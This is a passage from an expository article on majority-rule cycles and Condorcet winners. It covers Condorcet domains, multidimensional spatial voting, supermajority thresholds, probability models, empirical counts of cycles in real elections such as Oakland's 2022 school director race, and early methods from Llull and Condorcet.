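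Karpov and colleagues noticed that the largest domains on up to eight options contain two overlapping copies of a large domain with one option fewer. Their program therefore takes two such copies, each missing a different option, and checks that they impose the same restrictions on the options they share. Only the sets of three options that include both missing options then lack a restriction. The program tries different restrictions for these sets and keeps the largest resulting domains. The search took several days on a few thousand processor cores. Karpov and colleagues found that these domains lose their symmetry from 14 options onward, which they take as a possible sign that larger ones exist.

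Their records also imply that the maximum grows by a factor of at least about 2.198 per option in the long run, compared with 2 for single-peaked rankings. Ran Raz proved in 2000 that it grows no faster than some fixed factor per option. The number of all rankings grows faster than any fixed factor per option, so the share that a domain can include shrinks towards zero. The largest possible share is 9 in 24 with four options and about 1 in 180 with eight.

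### Classifying the domains

A Condorcet domain is maximal if adding any further ranking would make a cycle possible. A maximal domain can be small, because its restrictions may block one another. *Maximal Condorcet domains. A further progress report* (Puppe and Slinko, 2024) describes maximal domains with only four rankings, however many options there are.

If domains that differ only in the names of the options count as one, there are 3 maximal domains on three options, 18 on four and 688 on five. Dolica Akello-Egwel and colleagues extended the list to seven options, and found 256,895 on six. They also found a maximal domain on five options whose twelve rankings all put one particular option above another. Adding any ranking that reversed this pair would make a cycle possible.

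A domain is connected if any of its rankings can be turned into any other by swapping two neighbouring options at a time, without leaving the domain. The three-option domain abc, bac, bca, cba, where b is never worst, is connected. The domain abc, acb, bca, cba, where a is never in the middle, is not, because a would have to jump from first place to last. In *Equivalence of Connected and Peak-Pit Maximal Condorcet Domains*, Li (2025) proved Puppe and Slinko's conjecture that a maximal Condorcet domain is connected exactly when every three options include one that is never best or never worst among them. Li also showed that, in these domains, there is always a route between two rankings that never swaps the same pair twice. Earlier work had shown that on domains with such routes, if voters cannot gain from a voting rule by misreporting the order of two neighbouring options, they cannot gain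 from any larger lie.

Other researchers have recently questioned whether a domain's size is a good measure of voters' freedom. In the largest domain on eight options, only four can be anyone's favourite, whereas any option can be when the options are arranged on a line. Faliszewski, Jabrocki and colleagues (2026), in *Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains*, instead measured how far a voter with an arbitrary ranking would have to compromise. They counted the swaps of adjacent options needed to turn each possible ranking into the nearest one in the domain, then averaged the counts and rescaled the average so that a domain with one ranking scores 0 and the set of all rankings scores 1.

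Among the maximal domains on six options, the average score is 0.495, and the correlation between size and score is only 0.345. Fishburn's domain, the largest with 45 rankings, scores 0.538. A group-separable domain with 32 rankings has the highest score, 0.649. In that domain, the options have a fixed order, and every voter ranks each option either above or below all those that come after it. The domain's rankings are spread far apart, so an arbitrary ranking is seldom very far from one of them.

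As the number of options grows, the score of this group-separable domain falls towards one half, and Faliszewski and colleagues suspect that no Condorcet domain does better. The scores of single-crossing domains fall towards zero. But the score of the set of rankings that put a given hub first or second, which guarantees a winner without excluding cycles, approaches 1. Ruling out every cycle therefore seems to restrict voters far more than guaranteeing a winner does.

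### Do real voters meet the conditions?

Real preferences rarely meet these conditions exactly. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) tested a large collection of rankings of 15 options and found that 1.3 per cent of the profiles were single-peaked, 2.3 per cent single-crossing and 1.6 per cent group-separable. Nearly all of these were rankings of boxers, which barely differ from one another. Much of the collection consists of sports results and music charts, where a race or a week's chart plays the part of a voter, so it is weak evidence about politics. But the political data it cites are no more encouraging. In two sets of more than 10,000 ballots connected with Ireland's 2002 general election, making the preferences single-peaked would require removing over 95 per cent of the voters. (Placing the candidates on a plane instead of a line fits those ballots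 much better, but a plane does not exclude cycles.)

Large electorates are unlikely to meet such conditions. *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences* (Lackner and Lackner, 2015) proved that single-peaked profiles are extremely unlikely when every ranking is equally likely. With five options, a random ranking fits a given line with probability 16/120. There are 60 lines, so the chance that ten random voters all fit the same one is at most 60 × (16/120)¹⁰, or about one in nine million. Lackner and Lackner found that single-peaked profiles are much more likely when voters resemble one another, especially if their rankings cluster tightly around a common one.

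A single unusual voter can also stop a profile from being single-peaked. *Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (2012) gives the example of a large electorate in which everyone ranks the options a-b-c-d or d-c-b-a, except for one extra voter who ranks them a-b-d-c. The guarantee still holds here because the profile satisfies value restriction. Option a is never in the middle of any three options, and b is never in the middle of b, c and d. In a large electorate, though, a few eccentric voters can easily supply all six rankings of some three options, and then value restriction fails too.

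Condorcet winners are still common. *BallotRank* (2026) reports one in 536 of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States and in 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections. The conditions in this section guarantee a Condorcet winner however many voters hold each permitted ranking, but an election that violates them can still have one, depending on how many voters hold each ranking. For example, if 40 per cent of voters rank three options a-b-c and 12 per cent hold each of the other five rankings, the profile violates every condition above, but a beats b, b beats c and a beats c, each with 64 per cent of the vote.

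## What happens with several policy dimensions or a higher voting threshold?

When the options lie on a line and voters prefer those nearer their favourite, the median voter's favourite beats every other option in a majority vote. Many decisions involve more than one dimension, as when a council sets a playground budget and a library budget together. There is then usually no Condorcet winner, and a series of majority votes can lead from one policy to almost any other. A higher voting threshold can restore stability, but it also makes the existing policy harder to replace.

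The conditions that exclude cycles are of little use when policy has several dimensions. Kramer (1973), in *On a Class of Equilibrium Conditions for Majority Rule*, considered policies that vary continuously in several dimensions and voters with smooth preferences. Even modest differences in taste then violate the conditions, which are probably not much weaker in practice than requiring unanimity.

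### Three voters at the corners of a triangle

The spatial model treats each policy as a point in a space with one dimension for each issue. In its simplest version, every voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever of two policies is closer to it. With two issues, the perpendicular bisector of the segment between policies x and y separates the voters who prefer x from those who prefer y. Voters with ideal points on x's side prefer x, and those with ideal points on the other side prefer y.

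Suppose Ines's ideal point is (40, 40), meaning she wants to spend 40 thousand euros on the playground and 40 thousand on the library. Jon's ideal point is (60, 40) and Kay's is (40, 60), so the three points form a triangle.

Every policy loses to some other policy. No point lies on all three lines that run along the sides of the triangle, so every policy is off at least one of them, say the line through Ines's and Jon's ideal points. Moving the policy towards that line at right angles brings it closer to both Ines and Jon, who form a majority. For example, Ines's ideal point loses to (50, 50), which Jon and Kay both prefer.

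A series of such votes can also leave everybody worse off. Here the council starts at (45, 45).

| New proposal | Policy it replaces | Votes for the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| (54, 54) | (45, 45) | Jon, Kay |
| (54, 27) | (54, 54) | Ines, Jon |
| (27, 27) | (54, 27) | Ines, Kay |
| (72, 72) | (27, 27) | Jon, Kay |

All three voters prefer the starting point to (72, 72), so a fifth vote would complete a cycle. (A unanimous win is impossible in a three-option cycle, but not in a longer one.)

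Whether a Condorcet winner exists can depend on how voters measure distance. The textbook chapter *Collective choice with known preferences* also considers voters who add up the differences on the two issues. With an odd number of such voters, the point that combines the median on each issue, (40, 40) in the council's case, is always a Condorcet winner. With three issues, a Condorcet winner is no longer guaranteed.

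### Plott's condition

Some groups have an undominated point in the ordinary spatial model. Charles Plott found the condition for one in 1967, and *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) restates it. Take a policy x and a finite number of voters with smooth preferences. Suppose that at most one voter has an ideal point at x if the number of voters is odd, and that none does if it is even. Then no small move away from x can win a majority if and only if the voters with ideal points elsewhere can be paired so that the two members of each pair want to move in exactly opposite directions. If voters judge policies by distance from their ideal points, x must lie on the straight line between the two ideal points in each pair, and then no other policy can beat it.

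The pairing is sufficient because any move away from x takes the policy further from at least one member of each pair, so a move's supporters cannot outnumber its opponents. The pairing is also necessary when the number of voters is odd. As a line through x rotates, each side must always contain at least half the voters, counting those on the line as on both sides, or the larger side could agree on a move. Whenever the line reaches one voter, it must therefore reach another on the opposite side of x at the same moment.

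Almost any small change breaks this alignment. Suppose five council members have ideal points at (50, 50), (20, 50), (80, 50), (50, 20) and (50, 80). The policy (50, 50) beats every other policy. If the third member's ideal point moves from (80, 50) to (80, 51), a difference of a thousand euros on the library, (50, 50) loses to (49.99, 50.5) by three votes to two. The winning policy takes ten euros from the playground and adds 500 to the library.

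The limit on how many voters sit at x matters. If two of the five share an ideal point inside the triangle formed by the other three, that point is undominated without any pairing. A majority against it would need all three outer members, and no single move suits all of them. The point stays undominated if the outer members' ideal points shift slightly, but not if the two in the middle disagree.

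An even number of voters can also make an undominated point less fragile in a plane, and four voters always have such a point. If one voter's ideal point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, that point is undominated, even though the other three voters cannot be paired. Otherwise, the four ideal points form a quadrilateral, and the point where its diagonals cross is undominated.

When voters judge by distance, an undominated point beats every other policy if the number of voters is odd, but may only tie with some if it is even. On a finite list of options, such ties can prevent majority voting from ever reaching the undominated option. Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, give an example with four voters who all rank e third out of five options. Each of the other four options ties with e, and those four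 form a cycle, so voting can go round the cycle forever without reaching e. Bhattacharya and Ciardiello (2026), in *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations*, show that in the spatial model, under certain conditions, a finite chain of majority wins leads from any other policy to the undominated point. They assume an even number of voters, at least four, with no three ideal points on a line, and a single undominated point that lies inside the policy space and is nobody's ideal point.

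### From any policy to any other

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, studied majority voting when voters judge policies by distance in two or more dimensions. He proved that if no point is undominated, then for any two policies x and y there is a finite sequence from x to y in which each policy beats the one before it. This holds even if every voter likes y less than x.

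The proof can be understood through median lines, which have no more than half the voters on either side. With an odd number of voters, a policy loses to every point between itself and its mirror image in any median line. The sides of the council's triangle are median lines, and each vote in the table moved the policy almost to its mirror image in one of them. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) measures how far such moves can go by using the yolk, the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. If every policy can be beaten, some median line always has the current policy and the yolk's centre on the same side. Moving the policy almost to its mirror image in that line takes it further from the centre. A chair can repeat the step until the policy is so remote that the intended destination beats it.

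*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result well beyond preferences based on distance. In general, virtually all policies then belong to the same cycle set, so almost the whole space is like one block of a tournament.

In *Generic Instability of Majority Rule* (1983), Norman Schofield found that, when voters have smooth preferences, almost all profiles lack an undominated point in two or more dimensions if the number of voters is odd, and in three or more if it is even. With one more dimension in each case, almost all profiles have cycles throughout the space, so every region, however small, contains policies that belong to a cycle.

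### What the paths do not predict

These theorems establish that certain paths exist, but a committee need not follow them. Fiorina and Shepsle argued in 1980 that both equilibrium and its absence are properties of models, and that researchers still had to show whether they described real politics. (Laboratory committees, discussed later, provide one test.)

Procedural rules can remove most of the paths. Suppose the council may change only one budget at a time. At (40, 40), Ines and Kay oppose any change to the playground budget, and Ines and Jon oppose any change to the library budget. The policy therefore stays at (40, 40), although (50, 50) would beat it if somebody could propose both changes together. Fiorina and Shepsle call such a result a structure-induced equilibrium, because it depends on the rules as well as preferences.

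Even without such rules, moving outward is much harder than moving inward. Feld and colleagues show that a chair can reach any policy closer to the yolk's centre in at most two votes, but that no single vote can move the policy further from the centre by more than twice the yolk's radius. In the triangle, the radius is about 5.9 thousand euros, so moving the policy 100 thousand euros further out takes at least nine votes. The proposals would also have to swing back and forth across the space. If a norm rules out large jumps, outward movement is even slower. With a yolk of radius 1 and jumps of at most 6, one vote can move a policy outward by at most 0.58 if it starts 10 from the centre, and by at most 0.2 if it starts 30 from the centre.

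The chair must also know everyone's preferences, and voters must support each proposal they like even slightly better than the current policy, without considering later votes. Many parliaments put the existing policy into the final vote, which limits the chair to outcomes that beat it directly. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small compared with the spread of voters in most large groups. If they are right, majority rule would usually keep policy fairly central, even though some sequences of votes could lead to extreme policies.

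But foresight does not always protect voters. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) studies a chair who makes a new proposal after each vote, up to a known last round. In one example, the chair ranks four policies a-b-c-d, and the three voters rank them d-a-b-c, b-c-d-a and c-d-a-b. The existing policy is d and there are three rounds. The chair proposes c, then b, then a, and each proposal passes. The voters know in the first round that accepting c will eventually lead to a, and that if they reject it, the chair can still move from d to b in the remaining two rounds. Since a majority prefers a to b, they accept c. The group ends with a, although all three voters prefer d.

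Ali and colleagues prove that, given enough rounds, the chair always gets their favourite policy exactly when every other policy has an alternative that both the chair and a majority prefer. This condition almost always holds in the standard spatial model with three or more dimensions. The result needs a single proposer and a deadline, and earlier work they cite found that a chair has much less power when negotiations can continue indefinitely. Whether cycles give a chair great power therefore depends heavily on who may propose and when voting stops.

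### Raising the threshold

A group can also require more than a simple majority to replace one option with another. The game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura showed in 1979 how many options it then takes to produce a cycle. The Nakamura number is the smallest number of groups, each large enough to pass a proposal, that have no member who belongs to all of them. Cycles become possible only when the number of options reaches the Nakamura number.

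For example, suppose 100 voters require 75 votes for any change. Each winning group leaves out at most 25 voters, so any three leave out at most 75 in total, and at least one voter belongs to all three. Three options cannot form a cycle, because that voter's ranking would have to agree with every win in it, which is impossible. Four winning groups can each leave out a different 25 voters, leaving no voter in all four, so the Nakamura number is four. A cycle of four options arises if the voters divide into four groups of 25. The first group ranks the options a-b-c-d, and each later group takes the previous group's ranking and moves its top option to the bottom, so the last group's ranking is d-a-b-c.

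| Vote | For | Against | The 25 who vote against |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | 75 | 25 | b-c-d-a |
| b against c | 75 | 25 | c-d-a-b |
| c against d | 75 | 25 | d-a-b-c |
| d against a | 75 | 25 | a-b-c-d |

If q of n voters must agree, the Nakamura number is n/(n − q), rounded up. It is three under simple majority rule, except with four voters, when a majority is three and the number is four. With 100 voters, a threshold of 76 raises it to five, and a threshold of 99 raises it to 100. Only requiring unanimity or giving some voter a veto rules out cycles for any number of options.

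### Thresholds in a policy space

The Nakamura number can offer protection even in a policy space, which has infinitely many options, because the number of dimensions also matters. Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, considered a closed and bounded space that contains every point between any two of its points. If voters' preferences are continuous and favour compromises between policies they like, a policy that no other can replace is guaranteed to exist exactly when the threshold is above d/(d + 1) of the voters, where d is the number of dimensions. The threshold must therefore exceed one half on a line, two-thirds in a plane and three-quarters in three dimensions.

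A two-thirds threshold is not enough in a plane, as in the council, where two of the three members can always agree on a change. Any higher threshold guarantees a policy that no proposal can defeat, provided voters judge by distance. Each group large enough to pass a proposal has a smallest convex region containing its members' ideal points. Each such group leaves out fewer than a third of the voters, so any three groups share a voter, and their regions share that voter's ideal point. By a theorem of Eduard Helly, all these regions share a point if every three of them do. No winning group can prefer another policy to this common point. If one did, its members' ideal points, and therefore its whole region, would lie on the other policy's side of the dividing line, so the region could not contain the common point.

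*Social equilibrium and cycles on compact sets* (Schofield 1984) shows that a stable policy exists if preferences are convex and the number of dimensions is at most the Nakamura number minus two. With 100 voters and a threshold of 75, this guarantees a stable policy in up to two dimensions. With three or more dimensions, some electorates have a stable policy and others do not. A formula in McKelvey and Schofield's *Structural Instability of the Core* implies that almost none have one in 51 or more dimensions if the policy space has no boundary.

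Greenberg's threshold approaches unanimity as dimensions are added, because it allows for the worst possible arrangement of voters. In *On 64%-Majority Rule*, Caplin and Nalebuff (1988) showed that a threshold of 64 per cent is enough in any number of dimensions if voters are sufficiently alike. Their assumptions cover voters who prefer policies closer to their ideal points, provided the density of those ideal points is concave. Concavity means that the density halfway between two points is at least the average of the densities at those points, so the electorate cannot split into separate clusters.

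Under these assumptions, any straight cut through the average of the ideal points has at most about 63.2 per cent of voters on either side. If 64 per cent prefer x to y, the average must lie on x's side of the line separating the two groups of voters, so x is closer to it than y. Every successful proposal therefore brings the policy closer to the average, so no cycle can occur. If voters are spread evenly over a triangle, for instance, no more than five-ninths of them can agree on any move away from the average. If a third of them are at each corner, two-thirds can agree on such a move. The lower threshold is therefore safe only for an electorate without such clusters.

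A higher threshold favours the existing policy over its rivals. Miller points out that this violates neutrality, the equal treatment of options that May's theorem requires. Under a 64 per cent rule, 60 of 100 voters could have the same favourite, which would be the Condorcet winner, and still be unable to adopt it. The existing policy also becomes harder to replace as the threshold rises. If the three-member council required unanimity, every policy in the triangle would be stable, and the council would keep whichever one it started with. A 64 per cent rule in an electorate like the one Caplin and Nalebuff describe is less rigid, because voters can still replace a policy that is far from the average. Near the average, though, a minority of 37 per cent can keep a policy that the other 63 per cent would like to change.

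## How often is there no Condorcet winner?

Under the spatial model, a Condorcet winner should be rare when policy has several dimensions, but real elections with many voters nearly always have one. Simple probability models help explain the difference by showing how the risk of a cycle depends on the number of options and on how similar the voters' preferences are.

### Voters who rank at random

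The simplest model, called the impartial culture, assumes that every voter is equally likely to hold any ranking, regardless of the others' rankings. Three options have six rankings, so three voters have 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely profiles. A cycle arises only if the three voters hold a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b between them, or a-c-b, b-a-c and c-b-a. Each set of rankings can be assigned to the voters in six ways, so 12 of the 216 profiles, or 5.6 per cent, have a cycle.

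As the number of voters grows, the share rises towards 8.8 per cent. To see why, take one option, a. Four of the six rankings put a first or last, so that a wins or loses both of its comparisons, and two put it in the middle, so that it wins one and loses the other. The correlation between the two comparisons is therefore 4/6 − 2/6 = 1/3. With many voters, a's margins over b and c behave like two normally distributed quantities with this correlation, and both are positive with probability 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π), or about 30.4 per cent. Only one option can be the Condorcet winner, so we can add up the probabilities for the three options:

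probability of no Condorcet winner = 1 − 3 × [1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π)] = 1/4 − (3/(2π)) × arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.0877

Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025), in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, trace the formula for three options to Georges Guilbaud in 1952. The same reasoning applies to m options, but a Condorcet winner needs m − 1 positive margins at once. The risk of having no winner is exactly twice as high with four options as with three. *Condorcet Winner Probabilities* proves that, in very large electorates, every added option lowers the chance of a winner, and that this chance tends to zero as the number of options grows.

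| Options | No winner, equally likely rankings and very many voters | No winner, coin toss for each pair |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.8% | 25% |
| 4 | 17.5% | 50% |
| 5 | 25.1% | 69% |
| 7 | 36.9% | 89% |
| 10 | 48.9% | 98% |

The last column comes from a cruder model in which a coin toss decides each pairwise contest. A given option wins all its m − 1 contests with probability 1/2^(m−1), so a Condorcet winner exists with probability m/2^(m−1). Cycles are far more common in this model because an option's contests are independent. With ranked ballots they are linked, since a voter who ranks an option near the top supports it against almost every rival.

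A small committee with a long list of options is also unlikely to have a Condorcet winner. *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner* (2025) credits Robert May and Lisa Sauermann with the result that, when the number of voters is fixed at 2k − 1 and the number of options m grows, the chance of a winner is of order m^(−(k−1)/k). For three voters, k is 2 and the chance is of order 1/√m, so making a long list four times longer roughly halves the chance.

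### Why real electorates should do better

In a large electorate, the figure of 8.8 per cent depends on the population being exactly balanced between the candidates in every pair. This is the case if all rankings are equally likely, and chance then decides every contest however many people vote. If the population leans even slightly towards one candidate in a pair, the majority in a large enough electorate almost always prefers that candidate.

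Suppose again that 40 per cent of a population hold the ranking a-b-c and 12 per cent hold each of the other five rankings. Three voters drawn at random form a cycle 4.5 per cent of the time, only slightly less often than before. With 101 voters, the probability of a cycle is already below 0.5 per cent.

The Mallows model favours rankings close to a reference ranking. The more swaps of neighbouring options it takes to get from the reference ranking to another ranking, the less likely that other ranking is. As Caizergues and colleagues note, the top option in the reference ranking is the Condorcet winner with a probability that approaches 1 as the electorate grows.

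A lean toward certain rankings can also make cycles more likely, if those rankings themselves form a cycle. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, showed that some distributions make a winner much less likely than the impartial culture does, in which all rankings are equally likely. Some theorists had suggested that the impartial culture gives the lowest possible chance. If voters hold only the rankings a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b, with equal probability, three voters form a cycle in 6 of 27 cases, four times as often as in the impartial culture, and a large electorate almost always forms one. There is no obvious reason for a real population to lean this way, so the impartial culture is better used as a pessimistic benchmark than as a forecast.

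Cycles are also rare in spatial models when few options compete. In a model that Florenz Plassmann and Nicolaus Tideman matched to real ballots, three options form a cycle in about 5 per cent of elections with 100 voters, 0.5 per cent with 1,000 and 0.06 per cent with 10,000. This is compatible with McKelvey's theorem, which applies when any point in the space can be proposed. One of three particular points can beat the other two even when every point in the space is beaten by some other point.

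### Counting cycles in ballots

In 2014 Adrian Van Deemen reviewed 37 studies covering 265 elections, large and small, and counted 25 cases of Condorcet's paradox, or 9.4 per cent. He concluded that the paradox's practical importance was still unsettled. The percentage probably overstates how common cycles are, since researchers have more reason to write about an election with a cycle than one without. An earlier survey, *Condorcet's Paradox* (2006), found clear cases but no sign that they were widespread.

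Collections that include every available election largely avoid this problem. The counts in *BallotRank* are among the newest.

| Ballots | Elections or polls | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States, ranked-choice elections, 1998–2024 | 538 | 2 |
| Scotland, council elections | 1,070 | 14 |
| Australia, state and mayoral elections, 2015–2023 | 328 | 0 |
| Online polls on a free voting website | 22,309 | 5,884 |

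(The American figures include 28 elections for officers of the American Psychological Association.)

The online polls give very different results, partly because they are small. Those with a Condorcet winner averaged nine options and 33 ballots, and those without one include some with ties rather than cycles. Andrew Myers, who runs the website, analysed 10,354 of its polls and found cycles in 17 per cent of those with at least ten votes, 2.1 per cent of those with at least 100 and 1.2 per cent of those with at least 300.

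The rate also depends on what is being ranked. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* draws heavily on sports results and other rankings from outside politics, and 86 per cent of its profiles have a Condorcet winner. Another 8 per cent have no Condorcet winner but do have an option that loses to no rival and ties with at least one. Among rankings of cities, only 37 per cent have a Condorcet winner. An overall rate from pooled data therefore depends heavily on the mix of sources.

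The rate also depends on which elections researchers include. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, found one election without a Condorcet winner among 182. They left out elections in which a majority ranked the same option first, because that option is always the Condorcet winner. They estimate that there were at least 100 such elections, so the rate for all elections would be well below one in 182.

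### The Oakland cycle

The clearest documented cycle in a public election occurred in Oakland, California, in November 2022, when voters in one district chose a school director from Mike Hutchinson, Pecolia Manigo and Nick Resnick. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (McCune, 2023) gives the full profile of 26,432 ballots, which produces these results.

| Contest | Votes | Margin |
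|---|---|---|
| Manigo beats Hutchinson | 11,370 to 11,322 | 48 |
| Hutchinson beats Resnick | 12,421 to 12,165 | 256 |
| Resnick beats Manigo | 12,352 to 11,753 | 599 |

Oakland, like Alaska, eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices. Resnick had 10,015 first choices, Hutchinson 8,227 and Manigo 8,190, so Manigo should have been eliminated first, and Hutchinson would then have beaten Resnick. But the county's software wrongly ignored 235 ballots whose first line was blank or named a write-in candidate. This put Hutchinson 41 votes behind Manigo, so he was eliminated and Resnick beat Manigo in the final round. Resnick took office in December and later resigned, and Hutchinson replaced him in March 2023. The small error changed the winner because Resnick beats Manigo but loses to Hutchinson.

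About 30 per cent of the voters ranked only one option, and McCune treats them as indifferent between the other two. The 3,740 people who ranked only Resnick therefore don't count in the contest between Manigo and Hutchinson, which Manigo won by 48 votes. If 1,895 of them had preferred Hutchinson and the rest Manigo, Hutchinson would have won that contest and been the Condorcet winner.

The ballots provide some evidence that the cycle is genuine. Among Resnick's supporters who ranked a second choice, 3,180 chose Manigo and 3,095 chose Hutchinson. If voters who ranked only one option had split like the other voters with the same first choice, the cycle would remain, with margins of about 99 for Manigo over Hutchinson, 851 for Hutchinson over Resnick and 115 for Resnick over Manigo. *BallotRank*, which uses data from the campaign group FairVote, has slightly different margins for the original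 ballots (46, 299 and 557) but the same cycle.

The other American case is weaker. In the 2021 election for a council seat in Minneapolis, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 226 votes, Gordon beat Robin Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 19, according to *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election* (McCune and McCune, 2021). Voters could rank only three of the five options, and McCune points out that complete rankings might have removed the cycle. Voters could not give a complete ranking in 72 of the 182 elections that Graham-Squire and McCune studied. Missing rankings can either create a cycle or hide one.

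### Evidence from national surveys

Most countries do not use ranked ballots, so researchers have to reconstruct voters' rankings from surveys. In *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001) found a cycle in a poll that asked Danish voters to compare possible prime ministers two at a time. He noted that earlier research had found no real example in a large electorate.

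The largest study of this kind found almost no cycles. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys of 424,413 people after 253 national elections in 59 countries. They converted respondents' ratings of up to nine parties or candidates on an eleven-point scale into rankings, with equal ratings as ties. No cycle left any of the 212 parliamentary elections without a Condorcet winner. One of the 41 presidential elections, Peru's in 2011, did have such a cycle, but it disappeared when they weighted the answers to correct for under-represented groups of voters. They also checked all 8,099 sets of three options and found five cycles, most of them among options that all lost to a Condorcet winner.

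To test whether another sample might have produced more cycles, they drew 10,000 new samples from each survey's respondents. In 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections, none of these samples had a cycle. The Dutch election of 2017 shows how this can happen even when the contests are close. Among 938 respondents, the liberal party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 15, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 8. D66 also beat GroenLinks, so a cycle could arise if the first two results were both reversed. But only 50 respondents gave the ranking that favours both reversals, with GroenLinks above the VVD and the VVD above D66.

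The survey method requires some guesswork about missing and tied ratings. If a respondent had not rated a party, Barbaro and Kurella put it at the bottom of that person's ranking. When they used the party's median rating instead, some winners changed, but cycles remained just as rare. They got similar results when they added small random amounts to the ratings to break ties.

According to Barbaro and Kurella, another cross-national study, by Zuheir Desai and Tasos Kalandrakis, examined 196 parliamentary elections and found that in the vast majority no party strictly beat all the others. But every election had an undominated party, meaning one that no other party beat. The two studies therefore seem to disagree about how often a single party beats all its rivals, and neither supports the idea that cycles usually leave every party beaten.

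Voters' ratings of parties in these surveys usually reflect more than one dimension. Barbaro and Kurella needed three dimensions to describe the ratings in about half the elections and two in another third. Still, voters generally rated parties lower the further those parties were from them on the left–right scale. This pattern is enough to keep most electorates far from the random rankings that produce cycles, even though almost every possible ranking is held by some voters.

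### Riker and Mackie on the will of the people

The political scientist William Riker argued in *Liberalism against Populism* (1982) that cycles undermine populism, by which he meant the view that elections reveal what the people want and that governments should carry it out. Riker objected that different reasonable voting rules can choose different winners from the same preferences. In a cycle, the result can also depend on who sets the agenda, and politicians who expect to lose have a reason to raise a new issue that splits the majority. Outsiders see only the votes that took place, so they cannot tell which results came about this way. Riker concluded that voting cannot tell us what the people want and that its value lies in letting citizens remove their rulers.

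Riker supported this argument with historical cases, including the school-aid votes of the 1950s and the Wilmot Proviso, an 1846 proposal to ban slavery in territory acquired from Mexico. Gerry Mackie re-examined the cases in *Democracy Defended* (2003) and argued that cycles are rare in practice and that Riker had misread the evidence for nearly all of his examples.

In the case of school aid, for example, the House never voted between the original bill and no aid. If a majority would have preferred no aid, then no aid was the Condorcet winner, the House chose it, and there was no cycle. The recorded votes fit that account as well as they fit Riker's.

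The data support Mackie's view that cycles are rare in elections with large electorates. Where governments publish complete ranked ballots, anyone can check for a cycle, which weakens Riker's claim that outsiders cannot tell when a result depended on one.

The evidence better supports his point about voting rules. Barbaro and Kurella found that 93.4 per cent of winners under Borda's method, which awards points for each place in a ranking, were also Condorcet winners. But under proportional representation, the Condorcet winner was the largest party in only 61 per cent of elections. The choice of rule can therefore change who comes first even when there is no cycle.

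The data are much less informative about legislatures, where Riker found many of his examples. Unlike voters in an election, who choose from a fixed list, legislators can add options during a debate. Legislatures also rarely record full rankings, so researchers cannot count cycles there as they have in elections.

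## How did Condorcet and his early successors handle cycles?

Condorcet proposed breaking a cycle by dropping the majority judgment with the least support. With three options this gives a clear answer, but his instructions for more options are so vague that theorists still disagree about what he meant. His contemporary Borda avoided cycles by giving the options points. Later writers combined or reinvented these ideas, often without knowing the earlier work.

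### Llull's church elections

Pairwise elections are five centuries older than Condorcet's book. The Majorcan philosopher Ramon Llull described them in three texts, which Hägele and Pukelsheim (2001) translate in *Llull's Writings on Electoral Systems*. The earliest, probably written between 1274 and 1283, explains how 16 clergymen should choose one of themselves as prelate. They vote on all 120 pairs. Each time, the two being compared leave the hall, the others vote, and the winner gets a dot on a chart. If the two tie, both get a dot. Whoever has the most dots is elected. If several people tie for the most, they are separated by a further vote and then by drawing lots.

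Hägele and Pukelsheim estimate that this would have taken 10 to 20 hours. In 1299 Llull described a quicker system in which the winner of each vote stays in and faces the next person, so choosing among 16 people takes only 15 votes. An option that beats every other option wins under both systems. In a three-option cycle, however, each option gets one dot under the first system, and the last option to enter wins under the second.

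Llull did not discuss cycles. He believed that one person was the most worthy in the eyes of God and that a careful election would find that person. If most voters recognise the better person in every comparison, the majorities follow the true order of merit and no cycle can arise.

### Condorcet's remedy

Condorcet also thought of voting as a search for the truth, but he saw that majorities could contradict one another. With three options, his *Essai sur l'application de l'analyse à la probabilité des décisions* (1785) resolves the contradiction by keeping the two judgments with the largest majorities. In his sixty-voter cycle, the weakest judgment is a's win over b, by 33 to 27. Dropping it leaves the ranking b-c-a, so b wins. Option b loses to a by only 6 votes, while a loses to c by 10 and c loses to b by 24.

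With more options, Condorcet tells the reader in one passage to "successively reject from this impossible system the propositions which have the smaller plurality" (translated by Goto, Nakada and Fujishige (2026) in *A New Method for Finding the Schulze Winner Set*). An "impossible system" is a set of majority judgments that no ranking can satisfy. In another passage, he says to accept the judgments in order, starting with the largest majority, which can give a different result.

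Suppose there are four options, where a beats b by 1 vote, d beats a by 3, b beats c by 5, b beats d by 7, c beats d by 9, and a beats c by 11. There are at least four ways to apply Condorcet's idea to this example.

| Reading | Winner |
|---|---|
| Delete the smallest majorities until no cycle is left | a and b, with nothing to decide between them |
| Accept the largest majorities first, skipping any that would complete a cycle | a |
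| Choose the option whose worst defeat is smallest | b |
| Choose the ranking that agrees with the most votes | a |

The first method deletes a's win over b. The cycle a-c-d remains, so it then deletes d's win over a. This removes the last cycle but leaves no judgment between a and b. The second method skips d's win over a, so it can accept a's win over b without contradiction.

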